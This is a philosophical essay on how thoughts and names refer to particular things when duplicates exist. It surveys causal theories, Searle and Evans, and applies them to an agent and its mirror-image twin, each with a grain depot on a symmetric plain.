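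The sentence about square roots is a poor example of a description that picks out one thing. Minus one has two square roots, *i* and −*i*. Swapping every number *a* + *bi* with *a* − *bi* preserves all sums and products, so the swap is a symmetry. Any description in terms of adding and multiplying that fits *i* therefore also fits −*i*, just as any pure description that fits D also fits D′. Mathematicians call one of the roots *i*, but no algebraic fact determines which one. The sentence still works for Russell's purpose, since he only needed an example in which the problem of interpreting "the" arises without an egocentric word.

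Replacing "present" with "in 1905" doesn't answer Strawson's 1959 argument either. It removes the indexical but leaves "France" and a date, and both involve particulars, as the everyday descriptions of Mahler did. A duplicate sector could have its own France and its own 1905, so he can still ask how a speaker identifies ours.

The two men also had different aims. Russell says that he wanted to replace the confused thoughts of people who use descriptions with a more accurate one, and never meant to analyse their state of mind. *Individuals* is about how people manage to think and talk about particular things. A better language for science wouldn't explain that unless its users could identify particulars in it without indexicals.

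According to Smith's *Russell on Indexicals and Scientific Knowledge*, Russell argued in *An Inquiry into Meaning and Truth* that no description of the world needs egocentric words, but by *Human Knowledge* he thought them indispensable for stating the basis of empirical knowledge. In his reply to Strawson, Russell says that science tries to minimize the egocentric element but can never remove it from statements about experience. He also protests that Strawson's account of egocentric words is correct but not new, quoting his own earlier remark that "this" denotes whatever is at the centre of attention when someone uses it. He had added that the relation between the object and the particular use of the word stays constant, which is close to Kaplan's idea of character.

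Russell had a different reason from Strawson's for keeping egocentric words. He thought that we can learn basic words such as "red" only from examples in our own experience. Russell imagines explaining the colour to a blind man by holding a red-hot poker near him and saying that red is what he would see if he could see. That would work only because the man already has experiences of heat. This shows how someone comes to understand a word, but where she learned it need not affect what it applies to. A child here and her duplicate in another sector learn "red" from different tomatoes, but both can use it of anything red, wherever it is. If they learn "France" from maps and lessons that match in every detail, however, they end up with names for two different countries.

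## Can a causal history fix what a thought or name refers to?

The two children who learn "France" from matching maps have names for different countries, although neither child could state a difference between the countries. Strawson would say that each can start from where she is and describe a route to her own France. Around 1970 several philosophers proposed an explanation that would work even for a child too young to describe one. On their view, a name refers to the thing it was first given to, and later speakers pick the name up from one another. The children's words have different histories, so they refer to different countries.

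In *Naming and Necessity*, his 1970 lectures, Saul Kripke argues that speakers can refer to someone without having in mind anything that is true of that person alone. He is answering an argument much like Strawson's. If everything you associate with a name is true of two people, nothing seems to make you refer to one and not the other, so you must have in mind something true of only one person. Kripke replies that ordinary speakers often don't. Most people think of Cicero as a famous Roman orator and don't suppose that Rome had only one. Someone who has overheard the name "Feynman" may be able to say only that he's a physicist or something, which doesn't distinguish him from any other physicist, but if he asks "Who is Feynman?", he is still asking about Feynman.

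A speaker may have a description that fits exactly one person, but the wrong one. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt really did the work and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. "The man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" then fits Schmidt. If that description fixed what "Gödel" refers to, people who know nothing else about Gödel would have been talking about Schmidt, and Kripke thinks they obviously haven't been. Giuseppe Peano is a real example. Many people know him only as the discoverer of certain axioms for the whole numbers. Richard Dedekind discovered them first, but "Peano" doesn't refer to Dedekind.

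A more cautious description, such as "the man to whom people commonly attribute the theorem", cannot fix the reference of "Gödel" for everyone. People can attribute the theorem to Gödel only if they can already refer to him, so if everyone relied on this description, nobody's use of the name would refer to anyone.

Keith Donnellan's "Proper Names and Identifying Descriptions", also from 1970, has an example closer to the two depots. A man looks at a screen showing two squares of the same size and colour, one above the other. He calls the upper one "alpha" and the lower one "beta", since position is the only difference he can see. He is unknowingly wearing spectacles that turn his view upside down, so the square he sees on top is really at the bottom. If he now says that alpha has changed colour, he is surely talking about the square he saw on top, even though "the upper square" fits the other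 one. A defender of descriptions can answer that he had in mind "the square that looks to me as if it is on top". That fits the right square, but it isn't a pure description because it mentions the man himself.

### From a naming to a later use

In Kripke's alternative, parents name their baby and talk about him to friends, who mention him to other people, and the name travels "from link to link as if by a chain". A speaker at the far end refers to that person because the chain connects them. In rough outline, someone first names the thing by pointing to it or describing it, and anyone who later picks up the name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he got it from. In Kripke's example, someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark breaks the chain and starts another. The aardvark's name is still causally connected to the French emperor, but it doesn't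 refer to him. Kamp (2022) restates this account in *The Links of Causal Chains*, describing a name as a label that first serves a small core of users and then spreads from them through the community.

In a footnote to *Individuals*, Strawson allows that a speaker can identify a person through somebody else's reference to him, as in "the man Jones calls 'Cicero'". Kripke thinks this is a good insight but shows that it can give the wrong result. Suppose that a speaker picked up "Cicero" from Smith, who was talking about the Roman orator, but wrongly remembers getting it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. The description he would give, "the man Jones calls 'Cicero'", fits the spy. Kripke holds that the speaker is still talking about the orator, because he actually got the name from Smith.

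This seems to solve Strawson's problem. Suppose another sector of the universe contains a second Feynman, exactly like ours, whose neighbours gossip about him in the same words. A speaker here who has heard of Feynman at third hand has no description that excludes the second one, but he doesn't need one, because the second Feynman has never caused anyone here to say anything. The chain of talk leads to our Feynman whether or not the second one exists, and the speaker needn't know which is the case. The causal theory is therefore also consistent with Evans's point that a distant duplicate should not change what our thoughts are about. In Strawson's own reply to the duplicates, the listener in the concert hall could describe each step from the music back to Mahler. Someone who has forgotten where he heard "Feynman" can't describe the steps, but on Kripke's view they still connect him to Feynman.

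Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, extends the idea to words for kinds of stuff. He imagines Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps, which its people call "water", has a complicated chemical formula that he shortens to XYZ. In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have detected the difference. An Earth speaker called Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth might then have matched in every thought and feeling, but Oscar's word "water" applied to H₂O and his counterpart's to XYZ. Putnam concludes that a speaker's psychological state doesn't determine what his words apply to, and that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". He adds that he can't tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of one is exactly the same as his concept of the other, but when he says "elm" he means elms.

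According to Putnam, "water" works somewhat like a demonstrative. Someone points at a glass and says "This liquid is called water", and the word then applies to whatever is the same liquid as what is in the glass, even if nobody will know for centuries which liquids count as the same. So what the word refers to depends on both a link with a sample and the nature of that sample.

Twin Earth gives the causal theory limited support, because it shows that something outside the speaker matters to reference but not that this can separate things that are exactly alike. A later chemist could tell XYZ from H₂O in a laboratory, whereas no laboratory could tell D from D′. If we make Twin Earth an exact copy, with H₂O in its lakes, the two Oscars' word "water" applies to the same stuff. Their names for their mothers still refer to two women, though, and Strawson was asking about cases like that. For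 those cases we have to rely on examples like the second Feynman or Donnellan's squares.

### Trouble along the chain

Passing a name from one speaker to another can't make up for a failure in the original naming. Suppose a sailor announces that he will call the first dog ever born at sea "Rover", whichever dog that was. If a duplicate sector has its own first dog born at sea, the description fits more than one dog, and "Rover" has no bearer however many sailors repeat it. Kripke allows naming by description, so the problem arises for him too. His own examples avoid it because their descriptions mention particular things that people had observed. Urbain Le Verrier could have named Neptune before anyone had seen it, as the planet responsible for certain irregularities in the orbits of other planets, which astronomers had seen. A duplicate Neptune wouldn't fit that description, because it disturbs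 duplicate planets that Le Verrier had never observed. The London police called a man "Jack the Ripper" because he had committed *these* murders, and they had found the bodies. Kripke remarks that in most namings the namer has met the thing in some way and can point to it.

A name's reference can also change along a causal chain. In Gareth Evans's example, from "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973), "Madagascar", or a word like it, originally named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what sailors told him and applied it to the island. He meant to use the name as his informants did, which is all that Kripke's outline requires of him, and an unbroken chain leads from modern atlases through Polo to the mainland. Yet "Madagascar" now names the island. Evans proposed that a name refers to the main source of the information its users associate with it, which in this case is now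 the island. The philosopher Michael Devitt suggested instead that people ground a name afresh whenever they use it in the presence of the thing. On this view, centuries of sailors saying "Madagascar" while looking at the island eventually outweigh the original naming.

Both repairs keep the causal approach, so a second Madagascar in a distant sector still makes no difference unless it begins to affect people here. If half the ships that set out for Madagascar somehow landed on its duplicate without anyone noticing, half the information in our atlases would come from each island. After a few centuries there might be no fact about which island the name referred to. On the causal approach, a duplicate can make our words ambiguous only if it is a cause of our talk, whereas merely by existing it can stop a pure description from picking out one thing.

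Another difficulty concerns the naming itself. Suppose A faces D and names it "Granary". Light from the depot's front wall reaches A's eyes and leads it to utter the name. The causes of this utterance include the wall, its paint, the whole depot, the lamp overhead, the builders who put the depot there and the state of A's own eyes. Which of them did A name? Devitt and Kim Sterelny call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because it seems to matter that A names the thing *as* a depot and not as a wall or a lamp. Kripke admits a related difficulty about the rest of the chain. A causal chain probably connects "Santa Claus" with a historical saint, but children who use the name today are probably not referring to him. Kripke also imagines a teacher who picks a name arbitrarily and tells her class that George Smith once squared the circle. A man called George Smith happens to live next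 door to her. The name came from him, in a way, but it isn't clear that the children now believe anything about him.

One solution is to combine the causal path with a description. A thinks of the thing it is naming as a depot, and there is only one depot at the other end of the path, so the name refers to that depot. The problem of duplicates doesn't return, because D′ isn't on the path and the word "depot" only has to distinguish D from the paint and the lamp. A pure description can therefore be enough when something else has already limited the candidates.

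Causal history alone isn't enough to fix what a thought or name refers to. Kripke's outline already relies on a speaker's intention to use a name as someone else used it, and he says openly that he isn't explaining reference without using the notion of reference. The solution to the qua problem relies on the namer having the concept of a depot. For a goal that nobody has put into words, we would need something else to do the work of that intention or concept. We could look at what the agent does, such as whether it guards the grain or repaints the wall, but the same behaviour may fit several interpretations of the goal.

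### Writing the link into the thought

In a footnote, Kripke credits Robert Nozick with the following point. If someone could state the exact conditions for being a name's referent without using the notion of reference, then "the thing that meets those conditions" would be a description that always fits the right thing. Kripke doubted that anyone had such conditions to offer. David Lewis, in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), and Frederick Kroon, in "Causal Descriptivism" (1987), took the idea further. Lewis thought that Kripke's examples refute only descriptions that list famous deeds and similar facts. A speaker might instead associate a name with a description such as "the place I have heard of under the name 'Taromeo'", or "the causal source of this token". This view is called causal descriptivism.

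The description "the person this use of the name comes from" deals well with the cases so far. It picks out Gödel, the source of our uses of "Gödel", even though "the man who proved the theorem" fits Schmidt. It also works for the speaker who misremembers hearing about Cicero from Jones, because it doesn't mention Jones. There is also an argument that ordinary speakers have some such description in mind. Most philosophers expect people who hear the story about Schmidt to agree at once that "Gödel" still refers to Gödel, which suggests that these people already have some grasp of the rule.

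But a grasp of the rule may not be part of what speakers think when they use the name. English speakers can tell that "the red big ball" sounds wrong, but no rule about adjective order is part of what they mean when they talk about a ball. Small children also use names well, and it is doubtful that they have a concept of causation that would let them think about the source of an utterance. Devitt and Sterelny object that the description is also redundant. It fits Gödel only if he is the source of the name, and according to causal theorists that is already enough for the name to refer to him, so it is hard to see what thinking about the link adds. A causal descriptivist can reply that the description explains why this link matters rather than one of the many others, which would help with the qua problem. That seems to me the best reason for wanting the description.

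Causal descriptivists can handle duplicates only because their description, as in Lewis's formula, uses "this" to refer to the token itself. Suppose we replace "the source of this token" with "the source of a token of 'Taromeo' spoken by a tired man in a hat". A duplicated universe contains two such tokens, so the new description fits two places.

### Sally and her double

John Searle proposed a similar account of experience and thought in *Intentionality* (1983). He held that whatever connects our thoughts with the world must show up in the brain, since the brain is all we have to represent the world with. He therefore needed to explain how two people with exactly similar experiences can see different things, a problem he called the problem of particularity.

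In Searle's example, a man called Jones sees his wife, Sally, while on Twin Earth a duplicate of Jones sees a duplicate of Sally. Searle asks what about Jones's experience makes it an experience of Sally and not of her double. He isn't asking how Jones could tell the two women apart, which Jones might well be unable to do.

His answer depends on what he calls conditions of satisfaction, which are what must be true for an experience to be accurate or a desire to be fulfilled. An experience of a woman standing there is accurate only if there is a woman there and her being there is causing that very experience. The double on Twin Earth isn't causing Jones's experience, so she can't make it accurate. The experience of the double's husband has conditions of the same form, but only the double can meet those. Richard Rorty's review of the book in the London Review of Books gives a version in which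 you and your double are each stroking a rabbit, and the content of each experience is that a rabbit is present and is causing that very experience.

This explains why Jones is seeing the woman in front of him, but he also takes her to be Sally. If someone secretly brought the double to Earth to replace Sally, the double would cause his experience, but he would still be mistaken. Searle explains this through Jones's memories. Jones takes the woman he now sees to be the same woman who caused a series of earlier experiences, which he remembers because he had them. Sally caused those experiences, not the double.

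Searle treats Putnam's case in the same way. In online remarks titled *Searle on externalism* (2012), he agrees that a checklist such as "clear, colourless, tasteless liquid" can't define water. He thinks we can instead define it as anything that is the same liquid as "whatever is causing this visual experience", and that a mind has everything it needs to set that condition. So for Searle, as Wenzel explains in *Searle Versus Putnam*, the two Oscars are in the same physical state but the contents of their mental states differ.

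Kriegel reports in *Temporally Token-Reflexive Experiences* that many find Searle's account unfaithful to how perception seems to the perceiver. When Jones looks across the room, he notices Sally, not a causal relation between Sally and his experience. Searle can reply that we needn't notice conditions of satisfaction. For example, an order to leave the room is obeyed only if you leave because of the order, but the person giving it doesn't mention this.

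### What does "this very experience" refer to?

A more serious objection concerns the word "this". Searle says Jones's experience can be about Sally and not her double because it concerns the cause of *this very experience*. But the double's husband has an experience exactly like it, so Searle needs to explain why "this very experience" picks out Jones's experience and not the husband's. A qualitative description would fit both, and a further demonstrative would raise the same question. If the phrase picks out Jones's experience simply because Jones is the one having it, then a fact about Jones seems to fix the reference, rather than anything his experience represents.

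Searle replies that the objection treats the experience as though it contained a phrase. We use the words "this very experience" to state its conditions of satisfaction, but Jones doesn't refer to his experience or think about it. In Searle's terms, the self-reference is shown and not said. It means only that the experience is itself one of the things that must be a certain way for it to be accurate. Jones doesn't have to pick out the right experience, so he can't pick out the wrong one.

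This stops the regress, much as Reichenbach avoided pointing at the right token by letting each token refer to itself. But it makes it harder to say that the content of the experience explains why the experience is about Sally. On the reasoning Martin sets out in discussing experiences of identical twins, two experiences that are alike in everything their subjects can be aware of presumably share their content. Since each presents a different person, that content can't depend on which person is there. The content that Jones's experience shares with his duplicate's is a condition of the form "a woman is causing this experience". That condition gives us Sally only once we add that the experience in question is Jones's.

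Searle can count the experience itself as part of the content. The contents then differ, but only because there are two experiences, which was already true before we said anything about content. Kaplan would say that Jones and his duplicate have thoughts with the same character in different contexts. Putnam and Searle may therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Putnam is right that the type of state two duplicates share doesn't determine what they are thinking about, and Searle is right that each particular state, together with its conditions, does, provided that the world contains something that meets them. Rorty doubts that anything could show whether Searle has redefined "mental state" fairly or has made the problem trivial. He describes Searle's strategy as taking the outside facts that Kripke relied on and putting "facsimiles of them inside the speaker's head".

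Searle's account of names faces a similar difficulty. A speaker who knows about Gödel only from other people can think of him as the person those people call "Gödel". Searle calls this kind of content parasitic. Cohen (2008), in the student handout *Searle*, objects that this content depends on a causal account of how the name came to be attached to Gödel.

### A link that holds and a link described

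A facsimile of a causal link isn't a causal link. Let K(*x*, *t*) mean that *x* stands to the token *t* in whatever causal relation matters for reference. A looks at its own depot and has a thought, *t*, while A′ looks at the other depot and has an exactly similar thought, *t*′. Then:

- K(D, *t*) and K(D′, *t*′) are true;
- K(D′, *t*) and K(D, *t*′) are false.

If causal theorists are right, these facts make *t* a thought about D, even if A has never heard of causation. Suppose A tries to describe the link in general terms, as "a depot that bears K to a thought of such-and-such a type". D fits this description because of *t*, but D′ also fits it because of *t*′. Adding detail about the type doesn't help, since the two thoughts share all their details. "The depot that bears K to this very thought" fits only D when A thinks it, but A′ can think the same words, and then they fit only D′. They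 fit D in A's case because A is thinking *t* and K(D, *t*), and neither of these facts is a further description.

Putnam later came to doubt that causation could fix reference. He argued that "cause" is a word like any other, so if we can reinterpret all our other words while keeping everything we say true, we can reinterpret "cause" along with them. A causal theory of reference would then be just more theory, which needs interpreting like the rest. On the plain, for example, we can take A's name for D to stand for D′, its name for itself to stand for A′, and so on round the half turn. Every sentence that was true remains true, including "D is the cause of my thought".

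Lewis replied that Putnam had misunderstood causal theorists, who claim that causation itself fixes reference, whether or not we accept the sentence "causation fixes reference". This seems to answer the charge that a causal theory is just more theory, but it doesn't prove that causation can fix reference. A world whose causal relations are themselves symmetric is a harder test. His reply also limits what his own causal descriptivism can achieve. A description can fix the reference of a name only if the words in the description already refer to something, so descriptions can't have fixed the reference of all our words at once.

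Suppose a photographer takes a picture of each of two identical twins in the same pose, and the prints come out exactly alike. Each is still a picture of the twin who was in front of the camera. If she writes "This shows whoever was in front of the camera" on the back of both prints, both captions are true, but they don't help someone who has mixed up the prints work out which twin is which. Each print already showed its own twin before she wrote anything. Evans thought that comparing thoughts to photographs exposes a weakness in causal theories, because a photograph can be of someone even if nobody knows who it shows, whereas he believed that a thinker must know which thing she is thinking about.

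## Must a thinker know which thing it is pointing at?

Evans argued for this belief in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), which the philosopher John McDowell completed from his notes after Evans died at 34. He called it Russell's Principle, because Bertrand Russell had written that nobody can make a judgement without knowing what the judgement is about. In Evans's version, a person can think about a particular thing only if she can distinguish it from all other things. Grush (2018), in *Understanding Evans*, quotes three ways of doing so that Evans thought sufficient:

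- she can perceive the thing now;
- she could recognise it if she met it;
- she knows facts that distinguish it from everything else.

Evans's reason for the principle is that thinking is an ability. Someone who can think that Leonard the cat is tired can also think that he is hungry, or ginger, or anything else she has a concept of, so she must have some capacity that she uses in all these thoughts. Evans calls it an Idea of Leonard. He holds that she has an adequate Idea only if she knows what it would be for such thoughts to be true, which requires some grasp of what makes Leonard different from every other cat. At any moment, that difference is his location. She must know what it would be for him to be the cat at a certain place and time, though she needn't know where he is. Evans admits that he can't give a general account of this sort of knowledge, and much of the later dispute is about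 how much it requires.

Evans argues against the view that a thought, like a photograph, is of whatever caused it in the right way, and that the thinker needs no further ability to distinguish that thing from others. He calls this the photograph model. He agrees that thoughts based on perception, memory or testimony require a causal link with their object, but denies that the link is enough.

### Two steel balls

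In Openshaw's version of Evans's main example, Sam goes to an exhibition on Monday and sees a large steel ball hanging from a point and spinning. A blow to the head then makes him forget the visit. On Tuesday he returns and sees a different ball, exactly like Monday's, spinning in the same place. Later he reminisces about "that ball". His memory comes only from Tuesday's ball, so according to the photograph model he is thinking about Tuesday's ball.

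Evans agrees that this verdict is intuitive but rejects it. Sam couldn't recognise Tuesday's ball if someone showed him both, and nothing else he could do would show that he had that one in mind. This is a strong conclusion, as Putnam explains in his 1983 review of *The Varieties of Reference* in the London Review of Books, because it means that Sam has no thought about a particular ball even though he seems to himself to have one.

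The example depends on the stipulation that Sam doesn't think of the ball as "the one my memory comes from". Putnam says that for Evans this description wouldn't help, because it tells Sam how he might find out which ball he means without giving him an Idea of it. Openshaw thinks that if Sam had this description in mind, he would no longer be a problem case for Evans. Evans's wording fits Openshaw's reading better, since Evans would have had little reason to rule out the description unless it helped. The disagreement matters for agent A because "the depot I draw on" is a description of the same kind.

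Evans also tries to explain why we want to say that Sam is thinking of Tuesday's ball. Suppose a visitor tells a receptionist he would like to register a complaint, and she answers, "Then you want to see Mr X." The visitor has never heard of Mr X and may have expected to fill in a form. She credits him with a desire to see Mr X because she knows his overall goal and who can satisfy it. Similarly, Evans says, people who reminisce have the overall goal of thinking about whatever their memory comes from, so we credit them with a thought about that thing even when they can't have one. This explains how our verdict about Sam could be mistaken but doesn't show that the verdict is mistaken. The cases also differ in an important way, since the visitor has had no contact with Mr X, while Sam has stood in front of Tuesday's ball.

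### Can A tell its own depot from the other?

Like Sam, A would fail a line-up. If somebody put D and D′ side by side, A couldn't say which one it had been using, because no qualitative fact is true only of D. Unlike Sam, A is standing next to D and can perceive it.

Openshaw sets out what Evans requires for a thought such as "that depot" when it rests on perception. A must be receiving information from D, using it to form beliefs about the depot, and ready to go on doing so. It must also be able to locate D in relation to its own body, and through that in the world, and know how to find out what sort of thing D is. A can do all of this, and A′ can do the same with D′, but when they want grain, A walks to D and A′ walks to D′. Evans counts such dispositions as part of knowing which thing one is thinking about. He says that if we left them out, we couldn't explain why a person's "I" thoughts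 are about her and not about her double on Twin Earth.

So for Evans, A's relation to D does count as telling D apart from all other things. This is mainly a practical ability, and A needn't be able to state any fact that distinguishes the depots.

One might object that A must also be able to locate D in the world, not just relative to itself. Putnam raised a similar problem in the London Review of Books. Someone who is lost can see an eagle and think "That eagle is flying by terrifically fast", although she can't say where in the world it is. McDowell replied that she can still locate it as "up there", and that this ability makes sense only because people aren't always lost. A is never lost in the ordinary way, since it knows how far away the reserve is and how to get there and back. It lacks only a way of saying which end of the plain it is at without mentioning itself. Nobody on the plain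 could have that, so it would be strange to count it as something A has failed to learn.

Evans explains "I" along the same lines. David Smith explains in his review of *Thought, Reference, and Experience*, a collection of essays on Evans, that each of us gets some information, such as that we are in pain, through channels that can only carry information about ourselves. If A can feel that it is short of grain, it doesn't have to work out whose shortage this is, because it never feels A′'s shortage. José Luis Bermúdez, who edited the collection, objects that these channels can't be part of the meaning of "I". When you say "You are in pain" to me, you can express the thought that I express with "I am in pain", but you don't have my channel. Even if he is right, the channel still explains how A's information about itself stays separate from its information about A′.

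### Perception without knowledge

Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), argues that Evans and Strawson ask too much of the thinker. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge holds that every perceptual state has an element that singles out a particular thing and another that attributes properties to it. Which thing the state singles out depends on what causes the state. The perceiver doesn't need general knowledge about what distinguishes one thing from another. If she did, infants and most animals couldn't perceive things.

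Burge thinks perception takes more than a causal link, since an amoeba reacts to light without perceiving anything. He argues that perception begins with constancies, such as the ability to see a thing as keeping its size while one walks towards it. Many different arrangements of objects could produce the same pattern of light on an eye, and the visual system has to settle on one. To explain which one it settles on, psychologists consider what matters to the animal when it eats, moves about or escapes danger. This helps with the puzzle of whether A, when it named D, named the depot, the paint or the lamp, since a solid body that holds food matters more to A than its paint. On Burge's view, A's perception singles out D because D causes it and A's visual system works in this way. The perception of a much simpler creature that fed there would single out D for the same reason.

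Burge says that philosophers had already undermined Russell's Principle. He cites Kripke and Donnellan, and his example is that someone can think about a person "through a proper name" without being able to distinguish that person from others. Grush replies that this applies a result about words to thoughts, which Evans warned against. According to Grush, Evans thought that the photograph model came from confusing two claims. The first, from the causal theory of names, is that the right causal history is enough for a *word* to refer to something. The second, shown by other arguments, is that certain *thoughts* require a causal link with their object. Neither claim implies that a causal link is enough for a thought to be about something. Grush imagines someone silently repeating a sentence in a language she doesn't know. A name in the sentence may refer to a man, but she hasn't acquired a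 belief about him.

This answers Burge's argument from names but not his argument from perception, which doesn't depend on language. Grush's best reply to the argument from perception is that Evans demands less than his critics suppose. In an example of John Campbell's, an angled mirror makes a tomato appear to be where an identical tomato actually is. Campbell takes Evans to imply that the viewer can't think about the tomato she sees, and Openshaw makes the same objection using a waiter seen in a restaurant mirror. According to Grush, Evans requires only that she be able to *discover* where the tomato is. Evans does say that someone can think about a beetle eating away inside a beam before knowing quite where it is, and he compares her to an angler who feels a tug on the line. If that is all Evans means, many animals would also meet his requirement, and he and Burge disagree less than they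 seem to.

Grush also explains how A's perception can be of D when everything it registers is equally true of D′. He imagines a witness to a Mafia payment who removes the names from his report, leaving "X handed the loot to Y". The report may also fit a payment someone else saw, but we judge him as a witness by comparing it with the payment he saw. In the same way, "a depot with 10 units" fits both depots, but we judge A's eyesight by comparing that report with D. If someone took a unit from D and A still seemed to see 10, its eyes would have failed, even though the report would be true of D′.

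### Is a name enough?

Grush's defence relies on the possibility of referring to something without being able to think about it. Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, denies that this is possible for ordinary names. A lecturer begins, "David Hume was an eighteenth century empiricist philosopher", and every listening student can now use the name. For Evans, some of these students may be able to refer to Hume but not to think about him, since an adequate Idea of Hume takes more than hearing a name. Sainsbury asks how anyone marking their essays could tell these students from the others. He accepts that a person can recite a sentence without understanding it, as Grush's example requires, but says that learning a name isn't normally like that, and that using a name intentionally for someone is already thinking about them.

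He also argues that Russell's Principle risks being trivial. Someone who knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist can still say what she would ask him if he were the person standing in front of her. So she seems to know what it would be for Feynman to be the person at a certain place and time, which is what Evans requires. By the same reasoning, Sam would meet the requirement too, since he can wonder what he would do if that ball were in front of him now. Evans must want something stricter, but he leaves it unclear what.

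Sainsbury thinks the steel balls support the photograph model. Sam remembers only Tuesday's ball, which relates him to that ball and not the other. Evans also requires Sam to be aware of this relation, and Sainsbury finds that requirement unjustified. He says the same about pointing. Evans describes a blindfolded person who points in some direction and says something about "that person", and suggests that her words may refer to someone although she isn't thinking about anyone in particular. For Sainsbury, it is enough that she pointed at someone.

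If he is right, A's goal can be about D even if A has never reflected on its relation to D. But not every unique relation is enough. If any were, A's thoughts might equally be about D′, since D′ is the only depot that A's duplicate draws on. Remembering, perceiving and pointing seem to be the right sort of relation because in each, the thing affects the thinker or the thinker directs an action at it.

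### Getting enough right

Imogen Dickie (2015) keeps thought connected to knowledge without requiring the thinker to distinguish the thing from everything else. As Openshaw reports her view, a thinker's beliefs are about a thing if, given how the thinker justifies them, it would be bad luck for them not to match the thing and not mere luck for them to match it.

Her example concerns Nicolas Bourbaki, the name under which a group of mathematicians published their joint work. One reader takes Bourbaki for a single man and cares only about his proofs. Her beliefs about what Bourbaki proved are mostly true of the group. A biographer with the same sources concludes that Bourbaki was born in Lyons in 1910 and married seven times. Dickie and Openshaw agree that the reader is thinking about the group and that the biographer isn't thinking about anything. The photograph model has trouble explaining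 this difference, because both people get their testimony from the same source.

Openshaw proposes a weaker form of Russell's Principle. For a thought to be about a thing, the thinker must be interested in some range of properties such that any beliefs she formed about them in her usual ways could not easily have been false of that thing. She can make mistakes, as long as such beliefs would generally be true of it. He treats this only as a necessary condition.

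Dickie and Openshaw both want our thoughts to be about our own surroundings whatever exists elsewhere, a requirement Openshaw calls anchoring. Dickie says that forming a belief is a causal interaction with one's surroundings, and that this interaction would be the same whether or not another sector of the universe contained duplicates. Openshaw replies that this doesn't fit the rest of Dickie's account. Dickie also holds that someone who takes a patch of shadow for a hedgehog may be as justified as someone looking at a real one, which suggests that she counts two ways of forming a belief as the same if the thinker can't tell them apart. A and A′ would then form their beliefs in the same way, and nothing would make A's beliefs be about D in particular. Openshaw avoids this by counting the causal path from the thing to the thinker as part of how the thinker forms the belief.

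On the plain, his condition separates the depots by what would happen if they differed. If grain leaked from D alone, A would see the level fall and believe that its depot held 9 units, which would be true of D and false of D′. But if a single supplier always filled and drained both depots together and never made a mistake, A's beliefs about its stock could hardly be true of D and false of D′, so reliability would no longer separate the depots. Openshaw can still say that A is thinking about D, because the light that reaches A comes from D, but then the causal link determines which depot A is thinking about and A's reliability adds nothing.

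### When A loses its bearings

As long as A is at its depot, all these views can agree that its goal is about D. They disagree if A walks to the reserve and a dust storm spins it round, so that it no longer knows which way it came. The same happens to A′ on the other side, which keeps the world symmetric. A can see two identical depots, one in each direction, and wants to add grain to the one it remembers.

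According to the photograph model and Sainsbury, the goal is still about D, although A can only guess which way to walk. Openshaw, who thinks that Sam has a thought about Tuesday's ball, can say the same. If A walks to D′ and adds grain there, it has made a mistake, even if it never finds out.

For Evans, the answer depends on how A thinks of the depot. He allows that someone who saw a sheep cough on a hillside can think about that sheep later, even if there is a lookalike across the valley. She wouldn't search across the valley, and if someone showed her the lookalike and told her where it was, she could rule it out. But A would search at D′ as readily as at D, and can't rule out either. If A has only a memory image and the thought "that depot", it is in Sam's position. Its goal isn't about either depot, so adding grain to D′ neither achieves the goal nor fails to achieve it. If A can think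 "the depot I came from", its goal is about D again, but not every agent with a memory can think this. Hoerl (2024), in *Singular thought without temporal representation?*, reports Openshaw's later view that one can remember a thing, and so think about it, without doing so by remembering a particular event.

Suppose the storm passes and A, at D′, discovers from its own footprints that it came from the other depot. It would conclude that it had been filling the wrong one, and that seems to be what it was doing even before it found the footprints. Evans could reply that we say so only because we credit A with the overall goal of thinking about whatever its memory comes from. But if A has that goal, the goal already favours D, since A's memory comes only from D. That may be enough for a want, as opposed to a belief, because it determines which depot would have to gain grain for A to get what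 it wants, whether or not A could ever pick that depot out.

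## What does a causal pointer fix when the causal structure is symmetric?

A's memory favours D because it comes from D and not from D′. Every causal answer so far has relied on an unequal link like this one. To find out what happens when a thinker's links to two duplicates are exactly equal, we need a feature that all causal theories of reference share, whether they deal with names, perception or memory.

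Let *f* be the function that takes a token to the thing it refers to. If *t* is A's thought "my depot", then *f*(*t*) is D. Now suppose that what a token refers to depends only on qualitative facts, causal ones included. Causal theories seem to accept this, since a chain of speakers or a beam of light works in the same way whichever people and places it connects. Then for every symmetry *s*:

*f*(*s*(*t*)) = *s*(*f*(*t*)).

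The left side goes from A's thought to the matching thought on the other side of the plain, and then to what that thought refers to. The right side goes from A's thought to what it refers to, and then to the matching depot. Both end at D′. That is, matching tokens refer to matching things. This holds because the relation that makes *t* refer to D is qualitative, and a symmetry preserves all qualitative relations, so the matching thought bears the same relation to the matching depot. The rule for "my depot" obeyed an equation of this form, and we now have one for every word and thought.

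A test follows from it. Suppose that a symmetry leaves a token in place, so that *s*(*t*) = *t*. The equation then becomes *f*(*t*) = *s*(*f*(*t*)), which means that the symmetry leaves the token's referent in place too. So a token can single out a thing only if every symmetry that leaves the token in place also leaves the thing in place. (For a pure description the speaker's position counts for nothing, so every symmetry must leave the thing in place.)

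Because a token's causes lie in its past, *s* has to be a symmetry of the world's history, not just of how the world looks now. For example, two houses that look alike today have different histories if only one of them once caught fire.

A speaker's intention to refer to D doesn't settle the reference by itself, because the intention is also a token in the speaker's head, and something has to make it about D and not D′. If a symmetry swaps the depots and leaves everything in the speaker's head in place, the test rules out an intention about D as well.

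Passing the test doesn't show that a token refers to a particular thing. The equation would still hold if "my depot" meant the depot the speaker's duplicate draws on. The test can show that a pointer fails, but to show that one succeeds we also need an account of which causal links matter.

### Two agents with a depot each

On the plain with A, A′, D, D′ and C, the half turn is the only symmetry that moves anything, and it moves A's thoughts along with A. So any symmetry that leaves A's thought in place also leaves D in place, and the test doesn't prevent A's thought from being about D.

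This may seem odd, since D and D′ are exactly alike. The explanation is that the *pairs* are not all alike:

| Pair | The half turn takes it to | Does the agent draw on the depot? |
|---|---|---|
| (A, D) | (A′, D′) | Yes |
| (A′, D′) | (A, D) | Yes |
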